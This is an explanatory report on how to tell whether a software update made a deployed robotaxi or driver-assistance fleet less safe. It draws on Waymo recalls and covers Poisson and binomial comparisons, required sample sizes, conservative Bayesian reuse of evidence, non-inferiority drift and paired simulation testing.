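# Detecting whether a software update made a deployed AI fleet less safe

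## What a safety regression in a fleet is and why it is hard to see

A safety regression is an increase in risk, either overall or in one kind of situation, that a new software version causes in machines already in service. Cars are the main example. Robotaxis run an automated driving system, which is software and sensors that drive without human supervision. Many private cars have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human must supervise. Developers keep changing both kinds of software long after a car enters service, mostly through over-the-air updates, which the car receives remotely. A developer's fleet is all the machines in service that run its system, and a release, or version, is an identified state of the software that the developer sends out.

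Much of the public evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). After Waymo released a software update in August 2025, some of its cars drove on past school buses whose stop arms were still out. Waymo later documented this regression for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The evidence is usually less clear at first, because there are only a handful of incidents and the fleet has meanwhile grown and changed in other ways.

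### The life of a release

Engineers change driving software continually, but only some changes reach the road, and they go in batches. Most public information about this process comes from Waymo's own publications. Waymo (2025) noted that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that a system is ready, so other developers may work differently.

A release begins as a candidate, a fixed configuration of software and hardware intended for a particular vehicle, use and set of places. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run the candidate through simulated conflicts with other road users and check the resulting collisions and serious injuries against acceptance criteria. This is one of many tests. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews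 before approval, including cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and a predicted collision rate, which reviewers compare with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. Some criteria concern the engineers' work more than the car's driving, such as whether they have dealt with every known bug in scope.

The specialists who own each method write a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides whether to approve the release. The Board also decides how quickly the release goes out, in which cities, and with what ceiling on the fleet's mileage. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, and they describe the final weighing of the twelve criteria as qualitative. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how narrowly a given version passed,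 even though they can learn the approval steps.

Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that any decision to use a new version, including a software upgrade, requires its own determination of readiness. After approval, Waymo releases the software to the fleet in phases while staff check whether the cars perform as predicted. On-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour.

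A software update takes time to reach every car in a fleet. A Waymo release dated 7 November 2024 reached the last car on 26 December, seven weeks later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). An urgent correction a year later, sent out ahead of the normal schedule, still took twelve days, as Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). During a rollout, two identical-looking cars at the same junction may be running different software. The 2024 release was supposed to reduce collisions with gates and chains, and one such collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout. Whether to count it against the old version or the new one depends on which software that car was running, which cannot be determined from the date alone.

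### Some terms

Six concepts come up in every attempt to judge a release.

| Term | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An occurrence that an analyst counts, either a harm or a warning of one | A robotaxi hits a closed gate |
| Exposure | The opportunity for harm against which the analyst counts events | The miles a fleet drove, or the school buses it met |
| Event rate | Events divided by exposure | Two injury crashes in four million miles make 0.5 per million miles |
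| Confounder | Something that changes along with the release and also affects the event rate | The new version arrives in the week of the first snow |
| False alarm | A conclusion that a release raised risk when it did not | A developer withdraws a sound version after a run of bad luck |
| Statistical power | The chance that a comparison will reveal a real rise in risk of a given size | One week of driving would usually miss a 10% rise in injury crashes |

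The last two conflict. A developer who reacts to every cluster of incidents will often withdraw good software, while one who waits for strong proof will leave bad software on the road for longer. More driving data eases the conflict, but collecting it means driving more miles on the suspect version.

In a growing fleet, the number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as Enrico reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026), but its crashes per mile fell because its mileage grew even faster. The choice of which crashes to count also matters. Of Waymo's 186 crashes in the county in 2026 up to early October, 82 happened while the robotaxi was standing still. Some of those may have had little to do with the software, and including them all can hide a real change in how the cars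 drive.

### Four questions that sound alike

People who ask whether an update was safe may have any of four questions in mind, and each needs a different comparison.

A safety regression occurs when a new software version is less safe than the previous one. To detect it, an analyst has to compare the two versions under the same conditions. Waymo's school-bus fault counts as a regression because, as the company told NHTSA, the behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release, although the feature behind it was older.

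If successive versions of the software share a fault, comparing each with its predecessor won't reveal it, however careful the comparison. Finding it requires measuring the cars against a standard of how they ought to drive. Waymo's collisions with gates and chains are an example. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, and Waymo's filing with NHTSA mentions sixteen such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

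In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the school-bus correction had worked, since most of the known incidents came after the company said it had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is separately examining incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026. Incidents after the correction mean that the behaviour persisted, but the correction may still have made it less frequent. The fleet drove for about two months with the fault before the correction and nearly a year after it, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply. A second fault with the same effect, or a later release that undid the correction, would also produce incidents in that period.

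The fourth question, whether the fleet is safer than human drivers, gets most of the publicity. Waymo puts its injury crashes at 82% below those of comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Such comparisons are hard to make fairly. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) points out that robotaxi operators must report almost every contact, while people in the United States never report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Even a fair comparison would reveal little about the latest release, because it pools years of driving by many software versions. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles. A margin this large can also mask a regression. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes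 than human drivers could double its rate with one bad release and still have 64% fewer.

### Better overall, worse in one place

A release can lower a fleet's total risk while raising the risk in a particular situation. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes in 100 million miles, one of them at roadworks. A new version brakes better at junctions and prevents eight crashes over the same distance, but it misreads temporary lane markings and causes two more at roadworks. Crashes at roadworks triple, but anyone who looks only at the total will miss this because it falls from 40 to 34.

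A similar problem lay behind the November 2026 dispute between Waymo and the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing three that had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and one that had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars slowing the traffic. Waymo pointed to its overall safety record and told Sataua that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Both sides could be right, because crash rates exclude incidents without a collision and construction closures make up a small part of all driving. It is less clear that any single release caused the incidents, because similar ones had led to a pause in May.

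This is why the choice of exposure matters. Dividing school-bus violations by the number of school buses met estimates how often the car gets it wrong, whereas the rate per mile is tiny and shrinks further in summer, when schools close.

### Few events, shifting exposure, simultaneous changes

Serious crashes are rare, so a change in their rate is hard to detect. In the 7.1 million miles that Kusano and colleagues studied, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three crashes. By October 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At the earlier rate, a software version that stayed on the road for six weeks would have about five injury crashes, and one crash more or fewer would change its rate by about a fifth. Crashes in any one kind of situation are even rarer. When Waymo recalled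 its school-bus software, it knew of twelve related traffic citations and no collisions.

Exposure also keeps changing. Waymo's recall of the gate-and-chain software covered 1,212 vehicles, and the school-bus recall, for software one year newer, covered 3,067. In October 2026, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Its freeway service opened to California passengers in November 2025, stopped in May 2026, returned gradually from late July and stopped again in November.

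Where a fleet drives can by itself change its safety figures. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. If Waymo shifted miles from San Francisco to Phoenix, its combined advantage would grow with no change to the software.

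A software update's effect on safety is also hard to isolate because other things change at the same time. The school-bus correction went out in November 2025, the same month California passengers got freeway rides, and the release included other changes to how the cars behave around buses. According to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice, Waymo responded to a fault involving flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while engineers were still working on the software remedy. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the interim for the construction-zone fault. Such measures may well protect people immediately, but they make the later software remedy harder to judge because the cars now meet fewer floods and freeway closures. New vehicles complicate the comparison further. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a new version of the Ojai, one of its robotaxi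 models, days before it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio and San Diego.

Changes in the staff who support the fleet can also affect the results. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car what it is looking at when its software has trouble interpreting a scene, though Webb and colleagues stress that the car keeps driving itself. If the company hired more of these staff in the week of a release, the extra help might explain a fall in the number of stranded cars. Changes in how people report incidents are harder to track. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its first school-bus investigation, and the Austin school district later documented nineteen violations. Once a problem is in the news, bus drivers and parents have a reason to look out for it, so the count of incidents can rise even if the cars' behavior hasn't changed.

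### Who owns the cars

A robotaxi operator is well placed to resolve some of these difficulties. Waymo could tell NHTSA which cars had the faulty software and when each was corrected, because it owns them all. Webb and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a developer that keeps direct control of its cars can detect and repair problems in ways that a company selling cars to the public cannot. Such a developer decides which cars get a new version first and can keep the logs of every trip.

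With privately owned cars, the owners have much of that control. They install updates when it suits them, and those who install early may have newer cars or drive more than those who wait. A difference in crashes between the two groups could then come from the owners rather than the software. The hardware also varies. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026) describes updates that install only partly, cars with poor connections, and a change that works on most cars but overloads the computers in some, so that features stop working in a pattern that looks random across the fleet.

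Human drivers also make a regression harder to see. A driver who takes over in time prevents a crash that an analyst would have counted, while one who reacts badly may cause a crash that the software would have avoided. Kusano and colleagues excluded every crash that happened with a specialist in the driver's seat of a Waymo test car, because they could not separate the human's contribution from the system's. Driver assistance always involves a human driver, so the same rule would exclude every crash that happened while it was in use.

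Owning the fleet, however, helps the developer much more than it helps anyone else. Under the federal reporting order that Kusano and colleagues relied on, developers had to report their crashes but not the miles they drove, so a regulator with only those reports cannot calculate a crash rate.

Other fields faced parts of this problem before carmakers did. In a staged release, software developers try a new version on a small group of machines and stop if measurements cross limits set beforehand. Drug safety researchers have methods for monitoring rare harms after approval, because the trials before approval are usually too small to reveal them. Vehicle recalls come with a legal duty to repair safety defects, and they produce dated public records of which versions had a fault and when the developer says the repair arrived.

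## Theory: how many events show that one version is worse than another

Suppose a new version of driving software has six injury crashes over the same distance in which the old version had three. Its crash rate is twice as high, but if the two versions were equally safe, the new one would still have six or more of the nine crashes about a quarter of the time. Developers can use probability theory to calculate such chances exactly and to work out beforehand how much driving a comparison needs. For serious injuries, it needs far more than a single release ever gets.

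### The Poisson model

Analysts usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a version has λ crashes per mile and drives m miles, it will have λm crashes on average, and the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

Even with no change in the software, a version that averages three crashes over a given distance will have none 5% of the time and six or more 8% of the time. The typical scatter is the square root of the average count, so it is 58% of an average of three but only 10% of an average of a hundred.

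An example in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, uses this model for automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list its three assumptions: two events practically never coincide, the expected count grows in proportion to exposure, and one event does not make another more likely. Real fleets do not fully meet any of these assumptions. A flooded street can catch several cars on the same night because they all run the same software, and such clusters make counts vary more than the model predicts. An analyst who ignores this will raise too many false alarms. The average rate also varies with where the cars drive. Waymo's ranges from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

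### Comparing two versions without knowing either rate

A is the old version and B is the new one. Nobody knows either version's true crash rate, but we can still calculate how surprising B's count is by taking the total number of crashes as given and looking only at how they divide between the two versions.

If the counts are independent, the probability of a crashes on A and b crashes on B is the product of two Poisson probabilities. The total, n = a + b, also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λ_A m_A + λ_B m_B. Dividing the probability of the pair by the probability of the total cancels the exponential terms and leaves

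P(b given n) = n! / (b! (n − b)!) × p^b × (1 − p)^(n − b)

where p = λ_B m_B / (λ_A m_A + λ_B m_B). This is the binomial distribution, the same one that describes n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the two versions have the same true rate, λ cancels as well, and p is simply m_B / (m_A + m_B), B's share of the exposure. The analyst needs no estimate of the underlying crash rate at all.

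Say B drove a tenth of the miles and had five of the 20 injury crashes, so its estimated crash rate is three times A's. If the true rates were equal, B would have two of the crashes on average, and five or more only 4.3% of the time. Under the usual 5% rule, the analyst would raise an alarm. This test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a rise. The 4.3% is how often equally safe versions would produce a result at least this bad, not the probability that the versions are equally safe.

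Waymo uses the same theory to compare its robotaxis with human drivers. It calculates exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates, and it uses a binomial method that Nelson published in 1970 to calculate an interval for the percentage difference.

### How many events a comparison needs

When both versions drive the same distance and B's true rate is R times A's, each crash has probability R / (1 + R) of being B's. A doubling therefore changes the coin from 50% heads to 67%, while a 20% rise changes it only to 54.5%. Telling a 54.5% coin from a fair one takes a lot of tosses. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of crashes on both versions together is roughly

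n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The formula gives about 55 crashes for a doubling and about 750 for a 20% rise. It is inaccurate for very small counts, but the binomial distribution shows that eight crashes are enough to detect a tenfold rise. The analyst raises an alarm if B has at least seven of the eight, which happens 3.5% of the time by chance and 84% of the time when the rise is real. At these sample sizes, the test still misses about one real regression in five.

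Waymo publishes enough data to convert these counts into driving time. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Per million miles, they had 0.67 crashes in which anyone reported an injury and 0.29 in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Waymo rounds its rate for crashes with serious injuries or deaths to 0.01, but it also says that its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes, or 0.011 per million miles. Waymo's city totals through March 2026 add up to 220.6 million miles, so the fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. Waymo has given a weekly figure of more than four million.

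The table assumes that half the fleet runs each version at the same time. Miles are for both halves together.

| True rise in the crash rate | Crashes needed in total | Any reported injury | Airbag deployment | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 8 | 2 million miles, 4 days | 5 million miles, 9 days | 130 million miles, 34 weeks |
| Doubling | 55 | 55 million miles, 14 weeks | 126 million miles, 32 weeks | 3.3 billion miles, 16 years |
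| 50% | 150 | 180 million miles, 46 weeks | 410 million miles, 2 years | 11 billion miles, 53 years |
| 20% | 750 | 1 billion miles, 5 years | 2.4 billion miles, 12 years | 62 billion miles, 300 years |

The last column is uncertain because it depends on three crashes. A 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, so the true times could be a third as long as those listed or five times as long. Either way, a release that doubled serious injuries would be obsolete long before this comparison could detect the increase.

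Changes in injury crashes are easier to detect. Waymo says it doesn't break down its results by software release because smaller portions of mileage have less statistical power. That is a good reason when the outcome is serious injuries or the change is small, but a weaker one when injury crashes double. A doubling could now be detected in a fleet of this size in about three months, if a release stayed in service that long. Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that comparing an automated system with its earlier versions is methodologically possible.

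The comparison will often take longer than the table suggests, because the software has little to do with some crashes. If that is true of half of all injury crashes, a release that doubles the other half raises the total by only 50%, and the analyst needs 150 crashes instead of 55. Leaving out the irrelevant crashes helps, provided the analyst decides which ones to exclude before seeing which version was running in each. The comparison also takes longer if the fleet is split unequally. With a tenth of the fleet on the new version, detecting a doubling takes about 100 crashes and 35 weeks, rather than 14 weeks, although far fewer passengers ride with the suspect software in the meantime.

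A quicker method is to put the whole fleet on the new version and treat the old rate as known. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet should have about nine in 13 million miles, which takes three and a half weeks. Fifteen or more would trigger an alarm, and a doubled rate would produce that many nearly 80% of the time. Further miles on the old version would add little to this comparison, because the smaller sample contributes most of the uncertainty. In Waymo's example, which uses 34 of its own airbag crashes, extending the human benchmark from 100 million miles to billions hardly narrows the interval. The weakness of the quick method is that it attributes to the software the effects of everything else that has changed since the old miles were driven.

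### What zero events can rule out

For the most serious outcomes, a release will usually have no events. By the Poisson formula, if events occur at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of zero events in m miles is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives λm = 3.0, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is about three divided by the miles driven. If the true rate were higher, the probability of zero events over that distance would have been less than 5%.

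If the fleet drives 3.9 million miles in a week without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes is 0.77 per million miles. That is about 70 times Waymo's past rate, so a clean week rules out little more than a catastrophic increase. Lowering the limit to the past rate would take 271 million miles, or 70 weeks, without such a crash.

In the best-known use of this arithmetic, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2016 how far automated cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover that distance (Goodall, 2023, *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*). Scanlon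 and colleagues give a US rate of 1.20 for 2024, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in little more than a year.

The estimate is out of date in that respect, but it also assumes that the software never changes. If a release drove 27 million miles in seven weeks without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, nine times the national rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test fatalities separately, even with all its releases pooled.

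### Whether miles on the old version count

Standard statistical methods don't allow an assessor to add the old version's clean miles to the new version's, because they assume that the rate stayed the same throughout. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain that an assessor who follows these methods strictly must start again after every change. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 likewise accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions.

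Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that this rule may be too severe. A small change can ruin a reliable system but rarely does, so the old version's record is still some evidence about the new one. However, Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with a release that kept most of the previous version's software. No matter how many buses the earlier version had passed correctly, those encounters provided no evidence about the part that changed.

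Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to measure how much evidence of safety the old record provides. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and updates it as evidence arrives. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least confidence in safety.

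*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks the RAND example. Suppose engineers aimed to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident, before any road driving, that they succeeded. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 10% chance that the car's death rate is just above the human rate. The odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death is slightly more probable if the car is safe, so the odds rise with each such mile and reach 19 to 1 after 69 million. An assessor who began with 10% confidence would need 476 million miles without a death.

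The next step is to replace version A with version B. The assessor now also states a confidence, φ, that B is no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues calculated what B would need after A had driven its 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A (φ) | Further miles without a death that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

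One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80%, B needs more driving than A did, even though A's record is already available. This is because the assessor had a direct belief that A had probably met its engineering goal, but has only a weaker, indirect belief about B.

More clean miles on A can eventually reduce confidence in B. Up to a point they increase it, because they make it less likely that both versions are dangerous. But they also make it more likely that A is almost perfect while B is not, and with enough miles that possibility outweighs the others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues removed the paradox by requiring the assessor to have confidence φ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate is. Believing that systems built like B are usually better than systems built like A is not enough. Under this requirement, clean miles on A always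 help, but as they grow without limit, and before B has driven at all, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches φ and never exceeds it.

φ is therefore the most important quantity for anyone who releases software often. Salako and colleagues describe situations that could support a high value, such as removing a known defect or adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. But they note that even bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, so φ should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse. A routine driving release that changes many behaviours at once fits neither situation well. Estimating φ from past releases is also difficult, because a developer can count only the regressions it noticed, and the sample sizes above suggest that it would have missed many.

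The results are also conservative only relative to their assumptions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad call the method's caution "relative, not absolute", because the worst-case prior changes with the assessor's beliefs, the statistical model and the exact claim. They also cite earlier work in which small departures from independent failures had a large effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they find that logs showing when a safety monitor failed, but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

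Recent results suggest that evidence from old conditions can replace only a modest amount of evidence from new ones. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) modelled a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving added less and less. They left modelling software updates this way to future work.

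A more basic limit is that the method cannot test for regressions, because it takes as an input the belief that B is no worse than A. It gives a level of confidence that B meets some fixed standard of safety, and B could meet that standard comfortably while being twice as dangerous as A.

### Proving that a version is not worse

An ordinary test passes a new version whenever there is too little data to show that it is worse. In a non-inferiority test, the developer chooses a margin, the largest deterioration it would accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a larger one. Drug companies use such tests when a new treatment doesn't have to be better than the existing one but must not be much worse.

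The reversal requires a lot of data. If two versions are equally safe, ruling out a doubling of injury crashes with 80% power takes about 50 crashes, or 20 weeks of Waymo's driving. Ruling out a 20% rise takes more than five years, and ruling out a 5% rise takes about 10,000 crashes and 75 years. A developer that wants a tight margin has to apply it to events more frequent than injury crashes, or to simulation results.

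Margins also permit drift. If each release may be 5% worse than the one before, ten releases can each pass and leave the fleet 1.05^10 = 1.63 times as dangerous as at the start. Comparing the fleet with human drivers would not catch this for a long time, because a fleet with Waymo's 82% advantage over them could get 5% worse with each of 35 successive releases and still be slightly safer than they are.

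Biostatisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it in medical algorithms. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies update such algorithms under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review each time, but had not specified how the protocol should judge an update. Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for approving updates to an algorithm that diagnoses a disease. They tracked its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

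In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable by itself, but after two updates both measures had fallen. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, the algorithm consistently ended up well below its starting point on both measures.

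Comparing every update with the original version stops the algorithm from becoming much worse than the original, but it doesn't protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By then the original was so easy to beat that this rule did about as badly as approving every update. Comparing each update with the last approved version, the rule that had failed before, gave the best average accuracy.

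The rules that controlled drift in the simulations required an update to be acceptable against all previously approved versions, starting with the oldest. Each test also used up part of a fixed allowance for bad approvals. The company regained allowance as old tests dropped out of a moving window or, under one of the rules, when it demonstrated a real improvement. According to Feng and colleagues, the rules did not greatly reduce the chance of approving good updates.

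They assume in their guarantees that patients remain similar over time, and they warn that past data become uninformative if the ranking of versions keeps changing. The rule is harder to apply to driving. A hospital can run two algorithms on the same scan, but only one version controls a car when it meets a hazard. To follow the rule with real crashes, a carmaker would have to keep old versions on the road for comparison, including ones it had replaced for good reasons.

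### Testing many behaviours at once

A release can get better overall but worse in one situation, so a careful developer will test many behaviours separately, such as those around school buses, roadworks, emergency vehicles and cyclists. With 40 behaviours, each tested at the 5% level, a release that changed nothing would produce 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Checking each count every week as it grows would add more false alarms, unless the developer uses a sequential test.

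The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each behaviour is tested at a threshold of 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm for the release below 5%, but detecting a doubling in one behaviour now takes about 130 events instead of 55. Other procedures allow a few false alarms but limit the proportion of alarms that are false. This is reasonable if an alarm only leads an engineer to look at some recordings, but less so if it automatically withdraws the release.

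For rare behaviours the average will be below two, but this does not show that the new version is safe. With equal exposure, the chance that four events all happen on the new version by luck is one in 16, which is above 5%. A behaviour with fewer than five events therefore cannot trigger an alarm, however bad the new version is. Under the stricter threshold the minimum is ten events. If a dashboard tracks 40 behaviours and shows no alarms, most of them may have had too few events to trigger one.

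The correction matters much less when a release breaks a behaviour outright. If all twelve of the school-bus citations behind Waymo's recall came after the August 2025 release, and its cars had met as many school buses on the previous version, two equally safe versions would have a one in 4,096 chance of producing that split. Correcting for 40 behaviours raises the figure to about 1%. The calculation requires a count of the school buses met on each version and equally complete reporting for both.

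## Evidence without crashes: simulation, replayed drives and near misses

In a simulator, engineers can run two versions of the software through the same hazard before the new one carries any passengers. After release, they can also count near misses and other events that are much more common than crashes. Because crashes are rare, these methods measure something else, and their value depends on how closely that measure corresponds to the risk of a crash.

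### Running two versions on the same scenarios

A scenario is a short piece of traffic with a defined starting point, such as a cyclist pulling out from behind a parked van. Engineers take scenarios from recorded drives, or they build synthetic ones by choosing the road layout, the weather and the movements of other road users. A comparison of two versions then goes like this:

1. The engineers fix the set of scenarios and decide what counts as a failure, for instance any collision.
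2. They start the old version in each scenario. Many times a second, the simulator generates the sensor data for the car's current position, the software returns steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the car.
3. They repeat the runs with the new version, from the same starting positions and with the same random seeds.
4. They match the results scenario by scenario.

This is a closed-loop test, because the software's commands affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the software receives the original sensor recording, and engineers only compare its planned path with the recorded one. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes open-loop tests as efficient and simple but unable to capture interaction. A version that steers slightly too far left at every step can look almost perfect in such a test, because each step starts from the car's recorded position and the errors don't accumulate.

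Developers have compared releases in simulation for years. According to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019), Uber tested every release of its self-driving software on a set of representative road scenarios and flagged any failure in a scenario that the software had previously passed.

Matching the results scenario by scenario makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose engineers run 100,000 scenarios, and the old version fails 50 while the new one fails 60:

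| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 99,935 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 45 |

The versions had the same result in 99,980 scenarios, so those scenarios don't help show which version is worse. In the other 20, only one version failed. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed, and the new version would fail 15 or more of the 20 only 2% of the time. This is McNemar's test. An analyst who ran the versions on different scenarios could compare only their total failures. If the versions were equally good, the new one would have 60 or more of the 110 failures about 20% of the time, so the same ten extra failures could easily be chance.

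Pairing makes the comparison more precise because the 45 shared failures cancel out. For two independent counts, the variance of the difference is roughly the sum of the counts, 110, which gives a typical error of 10.5, as large as the difference itself. With pairing, the variance falls to 5 + 15 = 20 and the typical error to 4.5. The engineers would need more than five times as many scenarios to match this precision without pairing.

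Pairing helps less if the simulator gives different results for the same software. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that this happened in 43.6% of benchmark scenarios on CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. On MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three scenarios in 1,000 changed between runs. They had to use different driving software in each simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect.

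Such noise could easily hide the regression in the example. If the two versions shared only 25 failures instead of 45, with the same totals, the old version would have 25 failures of its own and the new version 35. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that bad for the new one 12% of the time. Engineers can measure the noise by running the old version twice, and reduce it by repeating each scenario and comparing failure rates. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, running each test on several simulators and prioritizing the results they agree on.

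### Traffic that does not react

Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that the simulator makes every time. In a replayed drive, for example, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that any departure from the recorded drive makes the test less valid. This is a problem for testing releases, because a new version most needs testing where it drives differently.

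In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with four academic driving models. They built simulated scenes from real recordings and ran 656 episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their path.

| Collisions in 656 episodes | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |

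In nearly all the collisions that disappeared, a recorded vehicle had rear-ended a test car that had slowed down or left its original path. A developer relying on replay could therefore mistake a more cautious release for a more dangerous one. The increase in at-fault collisions could have been due to chance. The four models ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, but the differences between adjacent models were too small to be reliable. These models crashed in a large share of episodes, so a commercial system's numbers would be very different.

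Replay can also hide a regression. Suppose a pedestrian in the recording stepped back onto the kerb because the car was approaching too fast. The simulated pedestrian will also step back when the new software is tested, even if that software would never have yielded.

Traffic that reacts has its own problem, because someone has to model how people drive. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simpler vehicles, about half of the episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse. The replacement also changed the amount of traffic, so the model of behaviour may account for only part of this. Li and colleagues did not test whether their own reacting traffic matches real driving.

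The simulated sensor data also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues counted a moment as trustworthy only if the car was within two or three metres of that path, depending on the driving model, and pointing within ten degrees of the recorded direction. With reacting traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened at trustworthy moments. Poor images could have contributed to the other 36%.

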